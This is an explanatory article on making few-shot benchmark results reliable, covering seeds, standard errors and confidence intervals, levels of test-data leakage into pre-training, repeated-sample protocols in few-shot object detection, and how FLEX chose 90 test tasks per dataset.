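# How few-shot benchmark results are made reliable: repeated tasks, several seeds and test data kept out of pre-training

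## What a few-shot score measures and how it can go wrong

In few-shot learning, a model learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier trains on hundreds or thousands of pictures of each thing it has to recognise, but a doctor or biologist studying an unusual disease or a rare species may have only five, or even one. Few-shot benchmarks recreate this shortage. Researchers take a large labelled collection, show the model a few examples from it, test the model on others, and report the percentage it gets right. That percentage depends on how well the model learns, but also on which examples the researchers happened to draw and what data the model had already been trained on.

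### The few-shot task, in pictures and in text

Suppose a model receives five labelled photographs: a lion, a school bus, a vase, a crab and an electric guitar. It then has to sort 80 unlabelled photographs, 16 of each, into those five classes. If it gets 36 right, its accuracy on this task is 45%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

This is a 5-way 1-shot task, where the "way" is the number of classes and the "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. The five labelled photographs form the support set, and the 80 test photographs form the query set. Many papers call the whole task an episode. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) set out the test in this form and introduced a dataset for it, miniImageNet, with 100 classes of 600 colour photographs each.

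The classes in a few-shot test should be new to the model, so researchers divide a dataset's classes into separate groups beforehand. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a common split of miniImageNet: 64 base classes with plentiful training data, 20 novel classes for few-shot testing, and 16 validation classes for choosing settings. Training on the base classes is one kind of pre-training, the large-scale training done before a model is given any few-shot task. Terminology varies a good deal, and Chen and colleagues included a table of equivalent terms, which lists "test set", "new task" and "meta-testing set" as other names for the novel classes.

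Pre-training produces a network that converts a photograph into a list of numbers, with similar photographs getting similar lists. For a new task, the simplest method compares the numbers for a query photograph with those for the five support photographs and picks the label of the closest. Vinyals and colleagues used a weighted vote, in which closer support examples count for more. Chen and colleagues' simplest baseline freezes the network and trains a new final layer on the support set for 100 steps. In all three methods, the model learns mostly from pre-training and uses the few labelled examples only afterwards.

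A few-shot score means little without the number of classes in each task (ways) and the number of labelled examples per class (shots). On 5-way, one-shot miniImageNet tasks, Vinyals and colleagues got 23.0% by comparing raw pixels, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Their best network reached 46.6% with one shot and 60.0% with five.

Language models have their own form of the few-shot task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 by placing solved examples in the prompt (the text the model receives), followed by one unsolved question. The solved examples act as the support set and the unsolved question as the query. Nothing in the model's weights changes. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, and for each test question they drew a new random selection. Few-shot prompting remains a common way to test "base models",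 meaning language models that have had pre-training and little else, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) notes. (The term has nothing to do with base classes.)

A few-shot score reflects both what a model could already do and what it learned from the examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with solved examples, but it scored 64.3% with none. On WebQuestions, another question set, the examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5%. Even a large gain may come from learning something as simple as the format of the answer. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% to 86.4% when Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in a blank and supplied solved examples. They suggest that the examples let the model infer that the answer should be exactly one word.

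### What a seed controls

A program makes its random choices from a starting number called the seed, so the same software will repeat those choices unless the seed changes. Studies differ in which choices depend on the seed.

The seed may determine which labelled examples go in the prompt. *TraceLLM* (2026), which uses language models to trace links between software requirements and related documents, tested five seeds, each choosing a different set of examples. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08, and some sets gave worse results than using no examples. The seed may instead determine the order of the same examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders and found that results varied little on tasks that need no reasoning, but on reasoning tasks the variation grew as the prompt got longer.

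When the model is trained, a seed can also set its starting weights and the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports runs that changed only those two things, and compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. A language model also often picks its words partly at random, so there can be a seed for generating the answers too. In the experiments in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), changing that seed alone moved the test score by at most about half a point, and nearly all the spread between runs came from training.

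So "averaged over five seeds" tells a reader rather little until the researchers name the choice that the seeds changed.

### Standard deviation, standard error and the 95% interval

Because one draw can be lucky, researchers repeat the test. Say they run n tasks and get the accuracies A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, with mean Ā. The standard deviation describes how far individual tasks typically lie from that mean:

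s = √[ ((A₁ − Ā)² + … + (Aₙ − Ā)²) / (n − 1) ]

The standard error describes how far the mean itself is likely to be off. For n independent results it is

standard error = s / √n

Adding tasks leaves the standard deviation of the scores roughly unchanged, because tasks differ in difficulty. It reduces the standard error of the mean score, but halving that error takes four times as many tasks.

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, give the usual recipe for turning this into a 95% confidence interval:

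Ā ± 1.96 × s / √n

The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The mean accuracy over many independent tasks follows that curve closely, even if the single accuracies don't. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value.

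Take a standard deviation of 10 points. With 600 independent tasks the standard error is 10 / 24.5, or 0.41 points, and the interval is about ±0.8. With five tasks the standard error is 10 / 2.24, or 4.47 points. Here 1.96 is too small a multiplier, because five results give only a rough idea of the standard deviation itself. Student's t-distribution allows for that. Its multiplier depends on the "degrees of freedom", here n − 1 = 4, for which Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives 2.776. The interval comes to about ±12.4 points. (With 1.96 it would have been ±8.8, which is false comfort.)

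| Independent tasks | Standard deviation | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 points | 0.41 | 1.96 | ±0.8 |
| 5 | 10 points | 4.47 | 2.776 | ±12.4 |

A standard deviation of ten points across tasks is realistic. Chen and colleagues averaged 600 tasks for each method, and their confidence intervals for 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet range from ±0.71 to ±0.85 points. These intervals imply standard deviations of roughly 9 to 11 points. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of query images in each task. In their comparison, ProtoNet scored 44.42% and MAML scored 46.47%. If scores are roughly normal, testing each method on a different single task would rank the two in the wrong order more than 40% of the time.

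The formula assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful when tasks share photographs. The interval also covers only the random choice that the researchers repeated. Running 600 tasks on one trained network averages out the randomness in which tasks were drawn, but if the network's starting weights happened to be favorable, that advantage affects all 600 results.

### Three levels of leakage

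The arithmetic above assumes that the test is new to the model. Leakage, or contamination, means that the model was exposed to test examples, test classes or test tasks before the evaluation. How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to claim.

The most obvious kind of leakage is when a query photograph or test question, perhaps with its answer, appears in the pre-training data. The model may then recall the right answer without using the support set. Rewording the question doesn't fix this. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) also count paraphrases and translations as direct leakage. In doubtful cases, they ask whether holding the benchmark back would have prevented the exposure.

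A model can also have trained on a class without having seen any of the test photographs. If it trained on a thousand labelled lions, it already has a category for lions, and the single lion in the support set only indicates that the label refers to that category. Vinyals and colleagues roughly measured the difference by removing 118 randomly chosen classes from the training data of a large ImageNet model and then running 5-way 1-shot tests. The model scored 93.2% on the removed classes and 97.0% on classes it had trained on, so it made fewer than half as many errors on the familiar classes. In a companion test, which removed dog breeds instead, they remarked that testing on the trained classes was "not one-shot". *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same objection to tests of CLIP, an image model whose huge pre-training collection probably covered most of the standard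 test classes.

Leakage of the same kind of task is harder to detect, because the examples and classes may both be new even though the model practised the skill in pre-training. Brown and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in pre-training. They described a spectrum from familiar tasks to new ones. Translation is clearly at the familiar end, since no model learns French from a few dozen sentence pairs, while they thought unscrambling words was more likely to be new. If the examples only triggered a skill the model already had, it is wrong to claim that the model learned *how to do* the task from them.

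The usual filters miss this sort of leakage. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to work out the day of the week from a date. The test table was absent from the training data, but 844 unrelated records in that data paired dates with days, so the model could recall the answers without calculating them. Angulo and colleagues point out more generally that a private test set keeps test items from leaking but doesn't prevent a model from already knowing the pattern being tested.

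In image benchmarks the nearest equivalent is pre-training on other classes from the same domain, such as other bird species before a test on birds. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, compared this with pre-training on a different domain, across eight datasets. Compared with no pre-training, same-domain pre-training added an average of 33.41 percentage points and different-domain pre-training added 23.75. They call the 9.66-point gap an optimistic bias, but whether that name fits depends on the use. The higher score is the relevant one for a naturalist who has thousands of labelled bird images and wants to add one new species. It is too optimistic for someone with five scans of a rare condition and no related archive. The gap also varied widely between datasets. It was about 2 points on miniImageNet and far more on the handwriting and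 music-notation sets.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a different scheme, which separates exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution. It suits sets of questions but has no separate level for classes. Few-shot learning needs one because a new class is often what the model is supposed to learn.

### Random error and bias

A reported score can miss the truth in two ways:

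reported score = true score + bias + random error

The "true score" here is the average accuracy the method would reach over all tasks of the intended kind, under the conditions the researchers claim. Random error comes from the draw of examples, the starting weights and the other choices that a seed fixes. It raises the score in some runs and lowers it in others, so averaging over more independent runs reduces it. Bias shifts the score in the same direction every time. Leakage usually biases the score upward, and so does tuning a model on labelled data that a real few-shot user wouldn't have. *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for few-shot language tasks, rules out such tuning for that reason.

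In terms of the average squared error, the two parts separate neatly:

average squared error = bias² + s² / n

Researchers can accidentally turn random error into bias by running five seeds and reporting only the best score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the reported score would therefore overstate the mean by about 2.3 points on average.

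Suppose leakage adds 5 points to the score on every task and the standard deviation is again 10. After 600 independent tasks, the confidence interval is ±0.8 points around a mean that is 5 points too high. Running 60,000 tasks narrows the interval to ±0.08 points but doesn't reduce the 5-point error.

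## Object detection: from one fixed training sample to thirty

An object detector finds and names the things in a photograph, drawing a labelled box around each bus, dog or person. In few-shot detection it has to do this for new classes after training on only a few labelled boxes of each. Until 2020 the usual benchmark came with one fixed set of those boxes, and papers reported results from training on that set. When one group trained its own method on other sets, the method's one-shot score fell by more than a third.

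### Five new classes and one set of examples

The benchmark uses PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with boxes around objects from 20 classes. Early papers each used their own data and settings until Kang and colleagues proposed a standard version, according to the survey *Recent Few-Shot Object Detection Algorithms* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). This version divides the classes into 15 base classes and five novel classes in three different ways, called splits. In split 1, the novel classes are bird, bus, cow, motorbike and sofa. The detector first trains on plentiful examples of the base classes, then receives 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 labelled objects from each novel class, and is then tested on the whole VOC 2007 test set.

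A one-shot score on split 1 therefore depends on five labelled objects. Kang and colleagues released the examples they had used, and later groups trained on the same ones, so no method had an unfair advantage from better examples. But the benchmark had only one task for each split and number of shots, while image classification had hundreds.

The usual score on VOC is AP50. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box well enough. The measure of overlap is "intersection over union" (IoU):

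IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

AP50 sets the intersection-over-union threshold at 0.5. A box of the right size that is too far left by a third of its width just meets that threshold.

The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over the levels of recall, and a split's AP50 is the mean AP over its five novel classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both missed objects and confident false alarms lower AP50, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that the detector found 40% of the objects.

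### Thirty samples instead of one

*Frustratingly Simple Few-Shot Object Detection* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed TFA, a method that trains an ordinary detector on the base classes, then freezes all but the last layers and retrains those on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every class. On the customary one-shot sample of split 1, TFA scored 39.8 AP50, twice the 19.9 of the best earlier method.

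Then they drew new training examples and repeated the few-shot stage. Over 30 samples the average was 25.3 ± 2.2, where the ± is a 95% confidence interval. Working back from it gives the standard deviation between samples:

s = 2.2 × √30 / 1.96 ≈ 6.1 points

Training on the usual sample gave a score of 39.8, which is 14.5 points, or about 2.4 standard deviations, above the average of 25.3. If the scores follow a normal curve, only about one random sample in a hundred would give a score that high.

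The other settings show the same tendency, though less strongly. TFA has 15 pairs of scores, one for each combination of the three splits and five numbers of shots. The customary sample gave the higher score in 12 pairs and was less than a point lower in the other three. The gap averages 5.2 points over all 15 pairs and 10.9 points over the three one-shot pairs.

The customary sample did not help every method equally, so it skewed the comparison. Wang and colleagues also reran FSRW, the method of Kang and colleagues, on 30 samples. Its one-shot average on split 1 was 14.2, close to the 14.8 it had scored on the customary sample. With two shots it averaged 23.6, well above the 15.5 it had scored on the customary sample. TFA still beat FSRW over 30 samples, but its one-shot lead shrank from 25.0 points to 11.1.

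The new protocol also reports scores on the base classes, because a detector can forget old classes while learning new ones. Those scores varied little between samples. TFA's one-shot average on the base classes of split 1 was 77.6 ± 0.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 for the novel classes. The detector had already learned the base classes from plentiful data before the few-shot stage, so changing the few-shot examples made little difference to them. With five examples per class instead of one, the standard deviation on the novel classes fell to about 3.4 points.

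### What a settled average proves

Wang and colleagues chose 30 samples by plotting running means: the score of the first sample, then the average of the first two, the first three, and so on up to 40, each with its confidence interval. The first sample is the customary one, so the one-shot curve starts high and then falls. On VOC it levelled off after around 30 samples. In the same plots for COCO, a larger collection with 60 base and 20 novel classes, the curves levelled off after about eight, and the researchers settled on ten. COCO scores vary less from sample to sample. For 10-shot COCO, the published interval of ±0.5 implies a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, probably in part because the score averages over 20 novel classes instead of five.

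A running mean flattens as samples are added because each new result has less weight, so a level curve is weaker evidence than it looks. After 30 samples, a result one standard deviation (6.1 points) from the average moves it by only 0.2 points. The standard error is still 1.1 points, so the average can look steady and be off by a point or two. Halving the ±2.2 would take about 120 samples.

Part of the curve's apparent settling comes from gradually averaging out the unusually high first result. If the other samples average about 25, the customary first sample still raises the mean by 1.5 points after ten samples and by 0.5 after thirty.

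The confidence interval is the better guide, and 30 samples make it usable but not narrow. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of TFA that differ in the final classifier. On the stricter AP, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the one-shot results on split 1 were 14.2 ± 1.4 and 12.2 ± 1.6, so the intervals overlap. Subtracting the two scores sample by sample might show whether one version is better, provided both trained on the same samples, but the published intervals describe each version separately. The COCO intervals are also slightly too narrow, because with ten results the multiplier should be 2.26 rather than 1.96.

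All 30 runs on a split use the same five novel classes and the same test photographs, so drawing new training samples, however many, can't show how much the results depend on those choices.

### New examples or a new training run

Changing the seed in this protocol selects new training examples and also restarts training, with random initial weights for the novel classes. The 6.1 points combine both effects, which can't be separated using the published averages.

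A study of medical image classifiers shows how to separate them. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 20 draws of training examples and trains three times on each draw. It first averages the three runs within a draw, then computes the standard deviation over the 20 averages. If the two sources of randomness are independent,

variance of a draw's average = variance from the examples + (variance from training) / 3

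The three runs on one draw also show how much the results vary because of training alone. But the 60 results shouldn't be treated as independent. If the examples cause nearly all the variation, there are effectively only 20 independent results, and an interval based on 60 would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, measured only the variation that comes from training. Their benchmark has 100 detection datasets, from aerial photographs to medical scans, with ten labelled objects per class for the few-shot test. They trained two sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on each dataset ten times, using a different seed each time. The seeds changed the starting weights and the random alterations to the training images, but the examples stayed the same.

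| Detector | Mean AP | Standard deviation, typical single dataset | Standard deviation, average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smaller) | 21.2 | 2.29 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8s (larger) | 23.2 | 2.36 | 0.32 |

So retraining on identical examples typically moves the score on one dataset by more than two points. The effect is far smaller when training data is plentiful. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points across three seeds for each of four detectors trained on ordinary COCO.

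The last column of the table roughly matches the square-root rule. If luck on one dataset is independent of luck on another, averaging over 100 datasets should divide the standard deviation by ten, to about 0.23. When two single runs on one dataset differ only because of retraining, the gap between them stays below about 6.4 points 95% of the time. For averages over 100 datasets, that threshold falls to between 0.6 and 0.9 points. In the benchmark's main few-shot results, YOLOv8s scored 23.4 and the larger YOLOv8m 23.1 under the same training method, a difference small enough to come from retraining alone.

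The steadiness has a limit, because nobody redrew the training examples. To choose them, Robicheaux and colleagues generated several random candidate sets for each class and kept the one with the largest boxes, because earlier work had found that large, unobstructed objects make the best training examples. In a trial on nuImages, a set of driving scenes, this raised one detector's score from 16.58 to 16.94 with five shots and from 17.24 to 17.48 with ten. The selection therefore gives the benchmark's few-shot scores a small upward bias.

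### How much four seeds can show

Thirty training runs are expensive, and many papers make do with three to five. The sign test shows how little that can prove. Suppose a researcher runs two methods with the same seeds and notes only which one does better each time. If the methods are equally good, each comparison is a coin toss, and the chance that one method or the other wins all n of them is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

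By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

| Seeds, all favouring the same method | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With four seeds, this test can't give a significant result even when all four agree, as Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) say of their own results in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*. They studied whether artificial images would help train a detector to recognise rubbish in front of a campus bin. They had 86 real photographs for training and 31 for testing, which is scarce data but not strictly few-shot. They ran their main settings with the same four seeds.

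Real photographs alone gave an average AP50 of 69.1. Adding a modest number of artificial images lowered it by 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from 11.4 to 2.0 points lower. Behbahani and colleagues read this interval only as agreement among their four runs, although an interval that excludes zero normally suggests a real effect. They computed it with a bootstrap, which draws four differences at random from the four observed ones, with repeats allowed, and averages them. There are 256 ways to do this, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the averages. If all four observed differences are negative, all 256 averages are negative too, so the interval must exclude zero. Two equally good methods will produce four differences of the same sign one time in eight, so an interval of this kind gives a false alarm at least 12.5% of the time rather than the intended 5%.

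The sign test ignores the size of each difference. A t-test uses the sizes and can reach p < 0.05 with four seeds if the average difference is more than about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the differences. But it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and four differences are too few to check that reliably.

The same study shows how a single seed can mislead. In one experiment, the researchers pasted images of hands into artificial pictures because every real photograph showed someone holding the object. If they had run only seed 2026, this would have looked like an improvement, scoring 73.9 against 69.6 for real photographs alone. But the other three seeds scored between about 47 and 60, and the four-seed average was 59.4, almost ten points below real photographs alone.

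That experiment was a second attempt. In the first, two of the six hand cutouts came from test photographs, and adding hands to the artificial pictures seemed to raise the score by 8.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero. After the group removed the leak and retrained, the gain was 3.4 points, with an interval from −6.3 to +19.9. The second attempt also used only three cutouts, so leakage may not explain the whole change. Still, running more seeds in the first attempt would not have exposed the leak.

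### Repeated runs in recent papers

A handful of papers from 2025 and 2026 can't stand for the whole field, but they suggest that the lesson of 2020 has only partly sunk in. *Prototype-Driven Adaptation for Few-Shot Object Detection* (2025) averages each VOC result over ten fixed draws of examples. *Attention-disentangled Uniform Orthogonal Feature Space Optimization for Few-shot Object Detection* (2025) prints two lists, one of single runs and one of averages over repeated runs. Seven methods appear in both. These are their one-shot scores on split 1:

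| Method | Single run | Average of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own | 64.3 | 52.0 |
| VFA | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| DeFRCN | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| FPD | 46.5 | 37.7 |
| FSCE | 44.2 | 32.9 |
| Meta-DETR | 40.6 | 35.1 |
| TFA | 39.8 | 25.3 |

Every single-run score overstates the method's average by 5.5 to 14.5 points, but only FSCE and Meta-DETR swap places in the ranking. Comparing one method's single-run score with another's average is more misleading. The paper's own method leads the single-run list, but its average of 52.0 is below those of ECEA (55.1) and OPN (53.7), which appear only in the list of averages. Neither list gives any measure of spread. If these methods vary between samples as much as TFA did, an average of ten runs has a standard error of about two points, so the 1.7-point gap between OPN and the paper's method is too small to rank them.

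Single scores with no measure of spread are still common on newer benchmarks. Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, lead one benchmark of six datasets by 34.9 to 33.6 in the one-shot setting, but the table shows no spread for either score. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* uses 20 of the Roboflow datasets and states that its main numbers come from single runs. It adds that scores in this setting spread by 20–28% across seeds, and that readers should treat differences below about one point on a single dataset as ties.

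A few repeats are enough when the effect is large. *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection* (2026) reports its main results on one fixed training sample, then checks them on three random ones. With ten shots on images of steel defects, the baseline scored 27.3 ± 2.1 (here the ± is a standard deviation) and the two new methods scored 53.5 ± 1.4 and 53.0 ± 1.8. Both methods clearly beat the baseline, but three samples are far too few to show which of the two is better.

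The most useful change is to test methods on the same draws and analyse the difference draw by draw, which is called pairing. Pairing removes the effect of draws that are easier or harder for every method, but a draw can still favour one method, and only more draws can average that out. *Decoding Frozen Vision Representations for Training-Free Few-Shot Pineapple Detection* (2026) scores all its methods on the same five draws, but it overstates the benefit in claiming that differences between methods therefore "never reflect differences between support sets". TFA and FSRW had the same training examples in 2020, and those examples still more than doubled the gap between them.

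*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026), on the related task of spotting defects in product images, uses ten paired draws. In its detailed comparisons, a difference is in bold only if it has the same sign in all ten draws. For any single comparison, this would happen by chance about one time in 500.

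## Language benchmarks: choosing 90 test tasks

A fixed computing budget can go toward more few-shot tasks or more test examples per task. Until 2021, language research groups divided it in very different ways. Bragg and colleagues treated the division as a design problem when they built their benchmark, FLEX, and settled on 90 tasks per dataset with about 470 test examples each. Their method has held up better than their choice of 90 tasks, which rests on a guess about how much tasks differ.

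### One task, five tasks or a thousand

FLEX tests text classification on 12 datasets. A model may have to decide whether a film review is positive, what topic a headline belongs to, or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task on HuffPost, a collection of news headlines, the software picks five to ten of 16 topics, then one to five labelled headlines for each topic, so some topics may have more examples than others. Each dataset has 90 tasks with labelled examples and 90 in which the model gets only the names of the classes.

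Bragg and colleagues compared this with six earlier test suites:

| Suite | Test tasks | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| FewGLUE | 1 | 32 in total |
| GPT-3 | 1 | varies |
| CrossFit | 5 | 16 or 32 per class |
| LM-BFF | 5 | 16 per class |
| SMLMT | 10 | 4 to 32 per class |
| Distributional Signatures | 1,000 | 1 or 5 per class |
| FLEX | 90 | 1 to 5 per class |

The number of tasks is low mostly because training takes so much computing time. Many language methods retrain a large model for every task, which took about 96 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) for UniFew, the model that Bragg and colleagues built to go with FLEX. At that rate, training for 1,000 tasks on each of the 12 datasets would take 320 GPU-hours, or about 13 days on one GPU. Testing takes much less time than training, so one way to save time is to run only five tasks and give each a very large test set, as the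 LM-BFF group did.

### Why a bigger test set doesn't make up for few tasks

A task's score can differ from the overall mean because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because its test examples happen to suit the model. A larger test set reduces only the second effect.

Call the model's true accuracy on task i aᵢ, meaning the share it would get right with an endless supply of test examples. Across all tasks of the intended kind, these true accuracies have mean m and variance s². (Here s describes true accuracies. Measured scores vary a little more.) Each test example is then like the toss of a biased coin, so with Q examples the measured score varies around aᵢ with variance

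aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / Q

The next step is to average this over tasks. The average of aᵢ² is m² + s², so the average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) is m − m² − s², or m(1 − m) − s². Adding the variance of the true accuracies gives the variance of one task's score, and averaging P independent tasks divides it by P:

variance of the mean = (1/P) × [ s² + (m(1 − m) − s²) / Q ]

The number of tasks divides the whole expression, while the number of test examples divides only the second term. *Tiny models from tiny data* (Landolsi and Kahl, 2024) proves the same result for image tasks. In its Theorem 1, the expression inside the brackets is m(1 − m)/Q + (1 − 1/Q)s², which is the same with the terms regrouped.

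Take a model with a mean accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks, so m = 0.70 and s = 0.10. With 75 test examples per task, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.20/75 = 0.01267. Dividing by five tasks and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.03 points, and Student's multiplier for five results, 2.776, turns that into ±14.0. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Tasks | Test examples per task | Total test examples | Equivalent independent examples | 95% interval |
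|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 375 | 83 | ±14.0 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 98 | ±12.8 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 105 | ±12.4 |
| 20 | 75 | 1,500 | 332 | ±5.3 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | ±2.3 |

Quadrupling the test examples in each of five tasks narrows the interval by barely a point. Spreading the same 1,500 examples over 20 tasks narrows it to ±5.3, partly because the multiplier also falls to 2.093. With five tasks, the interval cannot fall below ±12.4, however large the test sets are.

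The fourth column uses a correction from survey statistics called the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives it as 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of results per task and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between tasks. In the example, ρ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. Even with a ρ this small, 75 examples per task give a design effect of 4.5, so 375 test examples carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

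The last row of the table is close to the GPT-3 tests. FLEX's comparison lists GPT-3 as having one test task, but because every question had new prompt examples, each question counts in the formula as a separate task with Q = 1. This is a very good way to average out the luck of which examples are drawn, but it would take too long for a method that trains for a minute and a half on each support set.

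Landolsi and Kahl used the formula to save computing time. Their method generates thousands of artificial images for each task and trains a small network on them, which takes 6.41 GPU-hours per task, so the usual 600 image tasks would have taken about 3,800 GPU-hours. They calculated that, by testing on all the remaining images of each class, they could match the precision of LabelHalluc, an earlier method tested on 600 tasks, with only 118. They ran 120 and got an interval of ±0.50 points, compared with ±0.48 for LabelHalluc. (They give 25 test images per task for LabelHalluc, but the variance they quote fits 75.) Much of the reduction was possible because the new method's scores varied less between tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points compared with 5 for LabelHalluc. If the new method had had LabelHalluc's accuracy and spread, the extra test images alone would have reduced the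 number of tasks from 600 to only about 380.

### The FLEX simulation, step by step

The formula gives the true variance, but researchers have to estimate it from the scores, and the resulting interval may be too narrow. Bragg and colleagues therefore simulated the whole procedure on artificial results for which they knew the right answer.

1. They measured how long UniFew takes to train on a task and to answer a test example.
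2. They set total budgets from 24 to 84 GPU-hours and numbers of tasks from 5 to 150. For each combination they worked out how many test examples per task the remaining time would allow.
3. They chose a true mean accuracy, say 0.70, and drew a true accuracy for every task from a normal curve around it, with a standard deviation of 5 points.
4. For every test example they drew "right" or "wrong" with that task's probability, then computed the task scores, their mean and a 95% bootstrap interval.
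5. They recorded the interval's width and whether it contained the true 0.70.
6. They did this 1,000 times for each configuration, and repeated everything for true accuracies of 0.30, 0.35 and so on up to 0.95.

Coverage is the share of the 1,000 intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95%. Bragg and colleagues found that coverage came within one percentage point of 95% only with more than 60 tasks, whatever the budget.

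That threshold has much to do with the bootstrap, whose intervals are too narrow when there are few scores to resample, as with the four seeds in the waste-detection study. For five tasks, the bootstrap interval extends about 1.75 standard errors to each side instead of the 2.776 given by Student's t-distribution, and by a rough calculation it would contain the true value about 85% of the time. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biological data, uses Student's multiplier and counts each evaluation as one result. If task scores are roughly normal, this gives the right coverage even with five tasks, but the interval is then ±14 points, as in the example above. Five tasks are too few mainly because the estimate is so imprecise, and a better interval shows that imprecision but doesn't reduce it.

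### Why 48 GPU-hours

Bragg and colleagues ruled out the smallest budget, 24 GPU-hours, because its best design had too few tasks for adequate coverage. They then looked at how much each budget increase would narrow the interval. Going from 36 to 48 GPU-hours narrowed it by 13%, and the next three steps by 9%, 7% and 5%. They chose 48 GPU-hours, where the best design had 90 tasks and about 470 test examples per task.

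Those percentages are roughly what the square-root rule gives for any budget that grows in equal steps (√(36/48) is 0.87, a 13% reduction), so they are not a reason to choose 48 in particular. The choice was a judgement about how much computing to require, and the stated aim was a benchmark that groups without large computers could run.

The split between tasks and test examples has a firmer basis. If a task costs c₁ seconds to set up and c₂ seconds per test example, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

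Q = √[ (c₁ / c₂) × (m(1 − m) − s²) / s² ]

So large test sets make sense when training is expensive compared with testing, or when tasks are much alike.

For UniFew, c₁ was about 98 seconds, including a second or two for the version without labelled examples. Bragg and colleagues give the time per test example as "0.7–0.11" seconds. This must be a misprint, because at 0.7 seconds the final design would take more than 200 GPU-hours. It fits into 48 GPU-hours if each answer takes about 0.07 seconds, or 0.13 seconds for a test example answered both with and without the labelled examples.

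For those costs, with m = 0.70 and the simulation's s of 0.05, the formula gives a best split of about 250 test examples and 110 tasks. This would make the interval only about 4% narrower than 470 examples and 90 tasks would. Small changes near the best split therefore have little effect, but using only five or ten tasks would make the interval much wider.

### When 90 is too few

The result depends heavily on Bragg and colleagues' assumption that the standard deviation between tasks is 5 points. They later ran UniFew on all 12 datasets and published its few-shot scores, whose standard deviation exceeded 5 points on 11 of the 12. It averaged 7.9 points and was highest on MR, a set of film reviews, at 10.5. Little of this comes from the limited number of test examples, which alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points. Because variances add rather than standard deviations, removing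 that source would lower the average only to about 7.6.

A version of UniFew that had first trained on other language tasks was steadier, with an average spread of 5.6 points, but the spread still ranged from 2.5 points on some datasets to 10.6 on another. So a single assumed spread can't suit every dataset, or even every method on the same dataset.

| | Standard deviation of task scores | 95% interval with 90 tasks |
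|---|---|---|
| Simulation, at 70% accuracy | 5.4 points | ±1.1 |
| UniFew, average of 12 datasets | 7.9 points | ±1.6 |
| UniFew on MR | 10.5 points | ±2.2 |

To reach the ±1.1 that the simulation implies, UniFew would need almost 340 tasks on MR. (Standard deviations and intervals are easy to mix up here. Bragg and colleagues label every ± in one summary table a 95% interval, but the figures for the basic UniFew are standard deviations, about five times as large.)

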